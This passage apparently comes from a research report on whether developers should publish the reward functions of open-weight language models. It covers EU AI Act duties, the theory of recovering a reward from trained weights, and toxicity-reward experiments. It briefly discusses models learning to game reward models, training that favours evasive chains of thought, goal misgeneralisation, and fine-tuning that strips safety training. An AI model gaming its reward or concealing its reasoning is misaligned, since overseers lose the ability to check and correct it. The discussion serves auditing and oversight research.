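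Publishing an open-weight model's reward function probably adds little risk. As Zingg and colleagues explain, anyone with the weights can cheaply fine-tune the model to remove its safety training, which is easier than studying the reward for weaknesses. The risk is greater if the developer also sells a closed model trained on the same reward. Attackers can't change that model's weights, so they would have more use for a published reward function that lets them score its likely answers.

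Zingg and colleagues also argue that discovering a flaw in a model helps defenders less than discovering one in ordinary software. A software company can usually fix a bug with a small update, but nobody has a reliable and cheap way to remove a flaw from a trained model, and people can go on using the old weights. This applies to flaws that outsiders find through a published reward, but users would still benefit from knowing about them. For instance, a hospital that learns that a reward favoured confident answers can test the model for overconfidence before using it.

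In reply to the search engine comparison, the LessWrong author suggests a public "training" reward and a hidden "test" reward. Suppose the average score on the public reward rises from 0.60 to 0.90 during training, while the score on the hidden reward rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and then falls back to 0.65. The developer would have good evidence that later training was exploiting weaknesses in the public reward, and could go back to the checkpoint with the highest hidden score.

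But choosing a checkpoint this way lets the hidden reward influence the finished model, and if the developer does this often, outsiders are again missing part of what shaped it. The two rewards may also share a weakness. If the same annotators preferred flattering answers in both sets of training data, both scores would rise as the model became more flattering. The proposal is still useful, particularly if an independent organisation holds the hidden reward and the developer rarely consults it.

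Keeping the reward secret doesn't stop the model from exploiting it during training, because the optimisation finds the reward's weaknesses by trial and error. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), calls the reward model a "vibe check" and says that developers can't train against it for long before the model learns to game it.

### Whether a published reward is the one the developer used

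Sceptics can object that publishing a reward function proves little, because a developer could train on a different one. Users of open-source software can often compile the published code and check that the result matches the program they downloaded, bit for bit. Zingg and colleagues argue that nobody can practically do this for today's frontier models. Retraining costs too much, and two runs with the same code and data normally produce different weights.

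The differences come partly from rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 equals 1, but 10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) equals 0, because the 1 is lost when the computer rounds the sum in brackets. Training involves a huge number of additions, and different processors group them differently. The errors are usually tiny, but they accumulate over thousands of training steps.

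Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), at the company Gensyn, remove these differences in *OPEN-1B*. They fix the order of every addition, the order of the training data and the way random numbers are drawn, so that different types of processor give identical results. They trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Gensyn released the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a tool for repeating any of the 80,957 steps. An auditor can load a checkpoint, repeat a step on one machine and compare the result with the published record.

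The training run used 48 high-end processors for almost 28 days, so checking all of it this way would take a single processor more than three and a half years. Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many auditors each check a few steps. Making the run reproducible also made training about five times as expensive as with standard software. The library that makes reproducible training possible is proprietary, so auditors have to place some trust in Gensyn's tools.

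*OPEN-1B* only partly solves the problem of undisclosed rewards because its audit covers only pretraining. The released model is a base model, with no supervised fine-tuning, preference training or reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would be harder to audit because the training data would include answers that the model wrote during the run. An auditor would have to reproduce every answer and its reward exactly. A unit test that times out on a slower machine would break the match, as would any change to a judge model on another company's server.

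A hardware-based method called attested training might eventually help with verification. The developer trains the model inside a protected part of the processor, which signs a record of the code, the data and the resulting weights. If the code included the reward, the record would cover it. According to Zingg and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated this only for small models and for fine-tuning. Users would also have to trust the hardware manufacturer. Because the public could check the record only if the developer had published the code and data behind it, including the reward, verification is a poor argument for keeping the reward secret.

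Outsiders can already test a published reward against the model's behaviour. If the formula heavily penalises long answers but the model still writes them, they have reason to question the disclosure. A release with training logs, like K2-Horizon, allows a stricter check. Zingg and colleagues doubt that openness deters dishonest developers when the chance of detection is low. That doubt seems reasonable for a carefully hidden backdoor, but less so for a false statement about a large term in the reward, because such a term affects many answers.

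### The case for publishing

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on reinforcement learning, divides a machine-learning task into data, a model and an optimisation problem. Datasheets already describe data, and model cards describe models, so the paper proposes a third document for the reward. Designers and regulators would use it to discuss what a system should optimise for before anyone deploys it.

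The main argument of *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) is that a system's objective can matter as much as its predictions. Two navigation apps with identical models of traffic will suggest different routes if one minimises travel time and the other fuel use. A social network that promotes posts likely to attract long comments will have different effects from one that promotes posts likely to attract likes. Knowing only how well these systems predict would not reveal these differences.

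A Reward Report would record what the designers chose to optimise, which feasible alternatives they rejected, what they expected to happen and what evidence would change their minds. The designers would update it as the system changed. Gilbert and colleagues think a series of model cards can't replace a Reward Report, because a model card describes the finished model but not the reasoning behind its objective. They wrote example reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic controller.

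The proposal fits open-weight models imperfectly. Gilbert and colleagues were mainly concerned with systems that change after deployment as people use them, whereas downloaded weights stay the same until someone trains them further. Updates to a Reward Report would be most useful between releases, for instance to show that a developer had stopped scoring the chain of thought. A Reward Report is a written explanation, so it wouldn't let anyone compute a score. But where code would show only that a length penalty had a coefficient of 0.5, a report could also record that the designers added it after users complained, or that they knew it made some answers less accurate.

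*On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models* argues that releasing reward models would make it cheaper and quicker for smaller developers to train a model to behave well, because they would not have to build their own reward model. More people could also look for failures while the stakes are low. The paper also argues that the public should be able to see and help decide which values these systems promote. This argument applies most strongly to preference rewards, since checking arithmetic answers involves few contested values.

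The arguments for and against publication often concern different parts of the reward, which makes them easier to reconcile. Privacy and copyright are mostly reasons not to release data, and leakage is a reason not to release test items. Much of the benefit that Gilbert and colleagues describe would come from publishing the objective and the reasons for it, which a developer can do without releasing data or test items. Competition is the hardest objection to answer this way, because a clear account of what worked also helps rivals.

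### How much is a company's own choice

Companies in similar positions disclose very different amounts, which suggests that lawsuits and competition don't force them into secrecy. In most of the large categories that cover how companies build their models, Wan and colleagues found that some companies scored no points for disclosure and at least one scored nearly all of them. They conclude that "organizational choice is a core factor", because current conditions allow companies to disclose almost everything or nothing.

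This inference rests on 13 companies that differ in more than their willingness to disclose. IBM, which earned every point in this area, sells to businesses that may ask for detailed documentation, and its models are much smaller than the most expensive ones. It may also have less to lose from sharing a recipe. The index has no indicator for rewards, so the finding applies to them only by analogy.

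Mistral offers some support for the analogy. It got no points for disclosing how it built Medium 3, its flagship at the time, yet it published the full reward formula for Magistral the same year. It faced the same laws and competitors in both cases. The two models had different commercial roles, so choice may not fully explain the difference, but Magistral shows that the company could publish a reward when it wanted to.

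### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to document a reward. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that Article 53(1) requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation covering the development process and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. National authorities can also ask for it through the Office. The Act's *Annex XI* (2024) lists the minimum contents, including the training methods, the main design choices with their rationale, and "what the model is designed to optimise for".

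A reward function would be a natural answer to that last item, but the Act doesn't define the phrase. A provider could describe every term and coefficient, or just write that it optimised the model to be helpful and safe. The wording doesn't require code, reward-model weights or judge prompts. The required information also depends on "the size and risk profile of the model", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, an unofficial copy of the text.

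Companies that build products on a general-purpose model get a different set of documents. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, architecture, licence, input and output formats, and the tools needed to integrate it. The list has no item on what the model is designed to optimise for. The closest item covers the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated it. Preference data are training data, so a company could reasonably argue that the provider must disclose where its preference comparisons came from. The company would still not learn how the provider weighted them against other rewards.

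#### The exemption for open-source models

Many open-weight developers don't have to prepare either set of documents. Article 53(2) exempts a provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider doesn't have to publish anything about the reward to qualify. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, but neither duty requires them to describe the reward.

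The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude a model from the AI Act's open-source exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or imposes extra conditions once a company has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so it would not qualify. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such limits.

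The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. R1's base model used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. A model like R1 would keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it, despite its influence on other developers.

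A provider that loses the exemption must prepare both sets of documents. It must also meet the requirements in the second section of Annex XI, which cover evaluation, adversarial testing and model changes such as alignment and fine-tuning. These duties would give regulators a stronger basis for asking about a reward, but they don't require the provider to publish the answers.

#### The Code of Practice and enforcement

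The AI Act's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, includes a standard documentation form. Companies that sign its transparency chapter promise to keep their model documentation up to date and give relevant information to companies that integrate the model (European Commission, 2025). The chapter keeps the open-source exemption. The form repeats the question about what the model is designed to optimise for and reserves the answer for authorities. Its sample answer describes post-training on human preferences in one sentence, without describing a reward function, so a company could follow the example closely and tell regulators very little. Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the Code, although the Act's requirements still apply to it.

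The documentation duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can request documents and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Confidentiality rules that protect trade secrets cover anything the authorities receive under these provisions. Enforcement could therefore lead to better records without giving independent auditors access to them.

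### Openness definitions and American state laws

Voluntary definitions of open-source AI require more than the EU exemption does. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition (2024) requires the complete code used to train and run a system, including the training settings, which would cover a program that computes a reward and the coefficients it uses. It is less clear whether reward-model weights are covered, because the definition requires the parameters of the AI system, and a developer could argue that a reward model used only in training isn't part of the finished system. For training data, a detailed description is enough if the developer can't legally share the data itself.

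The Model Openness Framework, a classification from researchers working with the Linux Foundation, divides releases into three classes. The lowest class requires the weights, architecture and basic documentation. The middle class adds the training code, and the highest adds the datasets and intermediate checkpoints. The framework doesn't list the reward function as a separate component, so a release can qualify for the lowest class without disclosing anything about the reward. In the higher classes, reviewers would have to look for it in the code and data.

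American state laws on advanced AI focus on safety planning. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. When they release a new model, they must publish its intended uses, supported languages, output types and restrictions on use. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't list the reward among the required disclosures, though a developer might mention it when explaining how it reduced a risk. The duties in New York's RAISE Act similarly centre on safety plans and reporting serious incidents.

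## What theory says can be recovered from a trained model

An outsider who can't get the reward from the developer still has the weights, which training on that reward helped to set. Inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. For language models, a formula can recover the reward exactly, up to a constant for each prompt. It requires the reference model and β as well as the trained model, and it holds only if training reached the best possible policy, conditions that few releases meet.

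### The reward as a ratio of probabilities

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, derive the formula from the KL-penalised objective. For a single prompt x, training tries to maximise the average, over the policy's own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise:

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y) / β

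To see why the policy given earlier is the optimum, call it π* and divide by Z(x), the number that makes its probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

With this definition, the average to be minimised equals KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The policy has no effect on Z(x), so training can only reduce the divergence. The divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, which makes π* the optimum. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

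r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. Anyone with both models can compute it by running an answer through each, adding up the log probabilities of its tokens, and subtracting one total from the other. The second term involves a sum over every possible answer, and real text has far too many possible answers to compute it. But this term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out of any comparison between two of them.

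DPO depends on that cancellation. When Rafailov and colleagues put the implicit reward into the formula for preferences between two answers, Z cancels, so the language model can learn from the pairs directly. The implicit reward of a model trained only this way is the score that training fitted to the pairs. But with reinforcement learning, the developer had a separate reward function, and the implicit reward matches it only if training reached the optimum.

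### Inverting a small example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, the developer gives answer B a reward of 1 and the others 0, and β is 1. Then Z is 0.5 + 0.3 × 2.718 + 0.2, or about 1.52.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Trained probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 | −0.42 |

An outsider who has both sets of probabilities and knows that β is 1 can recover the gap of 1 between B and the other answers, but not the rewards themselves. Each log ratio is 0.42 lower than the reward, and this difference is log Z, which the outsider doesn't know. Rewards of 5, 6 and 5 would have produced the same trained model.

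An outsider who doesn't know β can't recover the size of the gap either. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0 with β at 0.1 also lead to probabilities of 0.33, 0.54 and 0.13, as do rewards of 0, 10 and 0 with β at 10. The outsider can still compare gaps. If a factual error lowers the log ratio four times as much as a spelling mistake does, the developer's reward penalised the factual error four times as heavily, whatever β was.

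The missing constant makes no difference to someone who wants to train another model the same way. It matters more to an auditor, who cannot distinguish a prompt on which every answer got full marks from one on which every answer got zero, because training favors no answer over another in either case. The auditor also cannot tell whether the developer scored good poems higher than good proofs.

The formula also suggests a test for whether a reward covered the chain of thought. If the developer scored only final answers, two chains of thought that lead to the same answer earned the same reward, so at the optimum their relative probability should be the same as in the reference model. If the reference model finds a frank chain three times as likely as an evasive one and the trained model finds them equally likely, something in training favoured evasion. The test requires the reference model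 but not β or Z. A model that stopped short of the optimum might fail it by accident, since training reinforces whichever chains it happened to sample.

### Correct or long

Suppose that, of three answers, B is correct and long, while A and C are wrong and short. The developer may have given 1 point for correctness, 1 point for length, or half a point for each. The reward could also have been 2 points for correctness with a penalty of 1 for length. All four reward functions give A, B and C rewards of 0, 1 and 0, and therefore produce the same trained model, so more samples of these three answers won't show which one the developer used.

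In theory, a short correct answer would settle the matter, and someone with the weights can write one and compute its log ratio even if the model would almost never produce it. But reinforcement learning scores only the answers that the model samples. If short correct answers hardly ever came up in training, the model's probability for one depends on how it generalised from the answers it did sample, so the log ratio is weak evidence of how the developer would have scored it. On hard problems, there may be no short correct answer.

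One response is to report the ambiguity instead of choosing a single reward. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer and infer a probability distribution over the weights. They pair answers from a model before and after reinforcement learning and treat the later answer as preferred. A wide distribution means many rewards fit these comparisons. They then add data in rounds and take a narrowing distribution as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking.

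This works if the new data separate the features. If correctness and length always occur together, the data determine only the sum of their weights, so the distribution should stay wide enough to allow one weight to rise as the other falls. But to make the calculation manageable, Bou and colleagues use an approximation that treats the weights as independent and so can't represent this trade-off. Given enough data, it would split the sum between correctness and length and give both weights narrow distributions. An auditor should check which features occur together before relying on a narrow distribution. The method also fixes the scale of the reward in advance, so a narrow distribution isn't evidence about the scale.

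### What behaviour leaves undetermined

In 1964, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer can infer the objective behind optimal behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell took up the machine-learning version in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In every case they studied, they identified degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, which gives a usable answer but not necessarily the true reward function.

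Their setting had no KL penalty, which makes the reward much harder to recover. An agent that only maximises reward normally settles on one best action in each situation, so its behaviour shows which action was best but not by how much. With a penalty, the agent spreads its probability over many answers in proportions that reflect their rewards. Training recipes that omit the penalty bring back the harder problem. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, any policy that is always correct is optimal, however it divides its probability among the correct answers.

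#### Reward shaping

A second kind of ambiguity appears when an agent takes several steps. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that a designer can add a certain type of bonus without changing which behaviour is optimal. The designer gives every state a number, called its potential, and pays the agent the change in potential at each step. This is called potential-based reward shaping. (The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with an earlier version in 1975.)

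For example, a model solves a problem in two steps and gets 1 point for a correct result. The developer adds a bonus of 0.4 for a sound first step, then takes it back at the end. A correct solution still earns 1 in total and a wrong one still earns 0, so the optimal policy is unchanged, and nobody could tell from the finished model whether the developer had used the bonus. A bonus that the model keeps can change the optimal policy, because it rewards a sound first step even when the result is wrong. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures to bonuses that aren't based on a potential. In one, a simulated cyclist earned reward for moving towards a goal, lost nothing for moving away, and learned to ride in circles.

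They also proved that any other kind of change may alter the optimal behaviour unless more is known about the environment. In text generation, each new state is known to be the old text plus the chosen token, so other changes to the reward may also be undetectable.

Even a record of the whole training run might not reveal whether the reward included a shaping bonus. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner given a shaping bonus makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with different estimates of how valuable each action is. The proof covers algorithms that store such estimates, and many current methods for language models don't store them. But it illustrates how a reward and a starting point can have indistinguishable effects.

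#### How much more a second environment adds

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly which rewards fit a given policy when training includes a penalty. Their penalty discourages predictable behaviour. Written for a KL penalty instead, the result is

r(s, a) = β log( π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) + v(s) − γ · E[ v(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and γ a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The function v can be any function, and each choice of v gives a different reward for which the observed policy is optimal.

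The policy doesn't fully determine the reward because it contains fewer independent numbers. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of n × k numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. The example with three answers had one state, three unknown rewards and two independent probabilities, which left one free number.

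For a language model, s is the text so far and a is the next token. If γ is 1, adding up the rewards over a complete answer cancels every v term except one that depends on the prompt. An auditor can therefore recover the answer's total score to the extent the earlier formula allows, but not how that score was divided among the tokens. For this reason, an auditor shouldn't read much into a token-by-token map of implicit reward.

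Comparing two agents can remove much of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that the behavior of two agents with the same reward but different discounts, or in sufficiently different environments, normally determines the reward up to a single constant. This could apply to coding agents that a developer trained on one reward with two sets of tools. It wouldn't help with chat answers that receive one score each, because every prompt keeps its own constant however many models one compares. Even for agents, the outsider would need to know that the reward was the same. The calculation can also magnify small errors in the estimated probabilities if the two environments are too similar.

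Preference data can also narrow the possibilities. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue what various kinds of evidence leave undetermined, even in unlimited amounts. Comparisons from annotators who sometimes make mistakes are more informative than perfectly consistent ones, because the rate of mistakes shows how much better one answer is than another, not only which is better. This inference depends heavily on the mistakes following the assumed pattern. Published comparisons also show only what the annotators preferred, and the developer may have added a length penalty or other terms to the reward.

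### Using a recovered reward somewhere else

Ambiguity does no harm if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same result. Skalse and colleagues therefore compare how much ambiguity the evidence leaves with how much is acceptable for a particular use. Most kinds of evidence are good enough for training another agent in the same environment, where a lot of ambiguity is acceptable, but much less is acceptable when the recovered reward is used in a new environment.

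Shaping causes little trouble in a new environment if the bonus still follows the states that the agent actually passes through. The problems come from rewards that depend on the outcome of an uncertain action. Suppose a coding agent submits a patch, and half of its patches pass review in the training environment. The developer's true reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so submitting is worth 0.5 on average. A false reward of 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure also averages 0.5, and would have trained the same behaviour. If 90% of patches pass in the new environment, submitting is worth 0.9 under the true reward and 0.1 under the false one.

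Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an action has different effects in the new environment, then for any average value one picks, some reward fits the original behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value in the new environment. The result covers all evidence that could be computed from the agent's estimates of long-run reward, including its policy. But it holds only if the reward can depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the action itself. Many rewards for agents depend on outcomes, such as whether tests pass after the agent has acted. The result doesn't apply to a reward that depends only on the text of a chat answer.

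For chat models, the corresponding risk comes from new prompts. The derivation applies only to prompts in the developer's collection, because the objective averages over those. Training still changes the model's answers to other prompts, since the same parameters produce all of them, and one can also compute the log ratio for those answers. But on these prompts the ratio measures how the model generalised, which may differ from the score the developer's reward would have given.

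### Where real releases depart from the assumptions

The theorems assume that the behaviour came from the process they describe mathematically. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is unlikely to hold perfectly in practice. For open-weight models, this assumption can fail in several ways, some worse than others.

Developers often release only the base model and the final one, without the reference model that came between them. Suppose that in the three-answer example the base model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. An outsider who used the base model as the reference would mistake the effects of supervised fine-tuning for reward, putting B ahead of A by 2.28 instead of 1 and finding a penalty of 0.22 on C that was not in the reward.

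Rafailov and colleagues had a similar problem in their dialogue experiment, where the model that had written the answers was unavailable. They made a substitute by fine-tuning another model on the preferred answers. This is reasonable for training a new model, but it could easily mislead someone trying to reconstruct an old reward.

Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. If the probabilities in the example had moved only halfway there, the recovered gap would be 0.52. The order of the answers would still be correct, but a larger model learns about different answers at different rates, which may change the order. Rafailov and colleagues provide some evidence that ordinary training falls short. They trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. PPO, then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm,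 earned less reward than DPO at the same divergence from the reference model, even with access to the true reward. No policy can earn more than the optimum at a given divergence, so PPO hadn't reached it. The models were small and PPO has improved since, but we can't assume that a much larger run ended at the optimum.

Many developers train in several stages with different rewards. If each stage reaches its optimum and starts from the result of the one before, the log ratio between the final model and the original reference is

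r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ + a constant for the prompt

An outsider with only the original and final models can recover only the sum of the two stages' rewards, each divided by its β. Suppose the first stage gives long answers an extra 1 point with β at 0.5, and the second takes away 0.2 points with β at 0.1. The contributions are +2 and −2, which cancel, so length appears to have played no part in training. With a checkpoint from between the stages, the outsider could recover both terms. If the second stage instead keeps the original model as its reference, its optimum doesn't depend on the first reward at all, so even perfect information about the final model wouldn't be enough to recover that reward.

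Distilled models such as GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V4, which learned by imitating separately trained experts, are another step removed from the reward. To recover an expert's reward from such a model, an outsider would need the expert's own reference model and a student that copied the expert accurately. If there were several experts, the result would also depend on how the student combined them. If the student's log probabilities were a weighted average of the experts' and all the experts shared a reference model, the implicit reward would be a weighted sum of the experts' rewards, each divided by its β. If the student averaged their probabilities instead, no such simple relationship would hold.

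Merging experts' parameters, as the K2 Team did, is harder still to reverse. Averaging parameters roughly averages log probabilities when the experts differ very little, but may not when they differ more. The merged model isn't the optimum of any objective the team trained on. An outsider would do better to apply the formula to an expert from before the merge, if the release includes one.

None of these failures produces an error message. Any model that gives every answer some probability is the exact optimum for some reward, namely its own log ratio. The formula returns a plausible score even for a merged model, a half-trained model or two unrelated models. That score always fits perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that anyone trained on that reward. Comparing two models that the developer trained on the same reward is a better check, because the gaps between answers' scores should agree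 up to a common scale.

Some researchers try to recover something less than the original reward. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) train a network to pick out the aligned model's answer from a set where the others come from an earlier version of the model. The network's score is then an estimate of the log ratio. Their initial formula includes β, but they later drop it, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. They accept that many rewards could explain the same policy, and look for one that accounts for how the model's behaviour changed. That is a reasonable goal for finding faults in a model, but it doesn't establish what the developer rewarded.

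### Whether the reward would reveal the model's goals

A more basic objection to all this effort is that even a published reward might not reveal what the model will try to do in situations that training didn't cover, which is what auditors most want to know.

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained model needn't represent its reward or want it. In the training methods used for language models, the reward is a number that determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces the computation that led to an action. Turner gives the example of a person who trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The agent is processing information about rubbish and bins as it does this, so training strengthens habits concerned with those things. The agent could come to care about the button, but the button's role in training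 doesn't guarantee that it will.

Experiments on goal misgeneralisation support part of this. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ignored it and ran skilfully to the far right. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) described an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the partner took a wrong route, the agent kept following and lost reward.

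In both cases the designers knew the reward, and it was correct, but they still couldn't tell from it what the agent had learned to do. These were small agents in simple games. A language model starts reinforcement learning already knowing a lot about what people are likely to want, so it may generalise better. But it also knows many more concepts that could happen to coincide with a high score.

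The objection works against treating a reward as a statement of the model's goals, but it is much weaker against using the reward to decide what to test. Someone who knows that the coin was rewarded, and has seen the training levels, can list what always occurred together with the reward: the coin, the end wall and moving right. The obvious test is to separate them. Someone who only watches the agent in its training levels would probably conclude that it was rewarded for reaching the end, and would have little reason to move the coin. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels reduced the problem considerably, so knowing what coincided with the reward also helped to fix it.

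The same reasoning applies to language models. Kimi K2's published criteria, for example, suggest testing for overconfidence. If a reward includes unit tests that the model could see, an auditor can change the tests and check whether the code still works. The reward alone isn't enough to list such tests, because the features that occurred together depend on the training prompts. The list will also be incomplete, since a model may have picked up on something nobody noticed. An auditor who tests only what the published reward suggests could miss a fault that a more open-ended search would have found.

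The implicit reward is still useful when the training reward has been published. An outsider watching the coin agent in levels where the coin has moved would infer a reward for reaching the end, which describes what the agent does even though it isn't the reward used in training. If an auditor has both the published reward and a good reference model, the prompts where the published and implicit rewards disagree are a sensible place to look for misgeneralisation, although unfinished training can also cause disagreements.

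## Experiments that rebuild the reward from a trained model

Researchers can test whether a reward is recoverable by training a model on a known reward, rebuilding the reward from the model, and comparing the two. Three studies have done this with language models of up to 8 billion parameters. Two of them share several researchers at Imperial College London, so they aren't fully independent.

### A toxicity reward in two small models

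In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two models with 70 million and 410 million parameters from Pythia, a family of small open models built for research. They used PPO with a KL penalty. The true reward was a toxicity classifier's score with its sign reversed, so less toxic text scored higher.

One experiment used maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning to rebuild the reward. Each training pair contains a toxic text, which represents the model before reinforcement learning, and a harmless text, which represents it afterwards. A frozen language model turns each text into a list of numbers (the model's internal activations), and a single linear layer turns those numbers into a score. Training adjusts the layer to raise the harmless text's score relative to the toxic one's, with a heavier penalty when the toxic text scores higher.

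The data came from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or harmless. The team used 1,500 comments for training and held out 500 for testing, half of them toxic.

The reported accuracy varies within the paper. The abstract gives up to 85%, while a figure gives 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. In the appendix, which has the most detailed results, the smaller model's rebuilt reward correctly classified 50% of the held-out toxic comments and 99.2% of the harmless ones, or 74.6% overall. The larger model's correctly classified 95.2% of the toxic comments and 74.0% of the harmless ones, or 84.6% overall. The appendix results are safer to use because the larger model's overall accuracy is consistent with the abstract. The higher values in the figure may come from a different point in training.

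All of these figures measure agreement with human labels. Agreement with the true reward matters more to someone trying to recover an undisclosed one, and it was only 72% for the larger model. That is not much better than the 64.2% from a failed run in the same appendix, whose rebuilt reward classed every comment as harmless. The failed run scored that high because the true reward also classed most comments as harmless. Together, the figures imply that the true reward classed about 36% of the comments as toxic and the larger model's rebuilt reward about 61%.

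Part of the disagreement may come from the cutoff. The method learns from differences between scores, so it doesn't determine where zero should lie, and a lower cutoff might have matched the true reward better. For example, one test comment tells someone to stop changing a Wikipedia page and ends with an insult. Removing the insult raised the true score from 1.28 to 4.13 and the rebuilt score from −8.74 to −2.27. The rebuilt score moved in the right direction, but the harmless comment was still classed as toxic.

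A more serious doubt is that the pairs in the successful runs appear to have come from labelled Jigsaw comments rather than the models' own answers. Joselowitz and colleagues describe this setup as learning from "perfect demonstrations", and their training results cover 750 comments of each kind. If that reading is right, the 84.6% is mostly evidence that a linear layer can learn to recognise toxic comments from labelled examples, and much weaker evidence that anyone can recover a reward from a model's behaviour.

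The method did badly on pairs from a model that reinforcement learning had barely changed. The smaller model's rebuilt reward classified everything as harmless, and the larger one's identified only 18.4% of the toxic comments. This failure makes sense, since a model that hasn't changed carries almost no information about its reward.

The team also used the rebuilt rewards to train Pythia again. For the smaller model, the measured probability of toxic text on a standard set of prompts fell from 12.4% to 6.7% with the true reward and to 6.2% with the rebuilt one. For the larger model, it fell only from 23.7% to 22.2% with the true reward and to 22.3% with the rebuilt one. Both effects are so small that their similarity means little.

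### Narrowing the range of possible rewards

*The Alignment Auditor*, which infers a distribution over rewards, fixes the problem with the pairs. Bou and colleagues had seven models continue the same prompts before and after reinforcement learning. The models ranged from Pythia with 70 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The true reward was again a toxicity classifier. Reinforcement learning changed these models a lot. For most of them, the share of toxic continuations on a set of high-risk prompts fell from between 12% and 26% to 2% or less.

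The main measure was pairwise accuracy, or how often the rebuilt reward scores the trained model's continuation above the earlier model's. It was 75.2% for Llama-3.2-1B and 77.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Size helped more on single texts, where the chance that a random harmless text outscored a random toxic one rose from 83% for the smaller model to 92% for the larger. In a second experiment, with a helpfulness reward model as the true reward, pairwise accuracy was 72.5% for the smaller Llama and 72.9% for the larger.

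The study's central claim is that adding data in rounds reduces the ambiguity. For Llama-3.2-1B, the measure of the distribution's width (the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance) fell from −196 with one round to −897 with five. Because the measure adds up contributions from every feature, a large drop can reflect a small change in each. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers in each internal activation. If each of them is a feature, the typical standard deviation of a weight fell by only about 16%. Pairwise accuracy didn't improve (76.0% with one round, 75.2% with five).

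Retraining gave better evidence that the later rounds helped. When trained on the reward from the first round, the original Llama-3.2-1B learned to write meaningless fragments with no toxic words, such as "Edit. And". When trained on rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent continuations, and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward, averaged over five runs. So two rebuilt rewards can rank pairs about equally well and still produce very different models. An auditor who reports only pairwise accuracy could be relying on a reward that fails when used to train a model.

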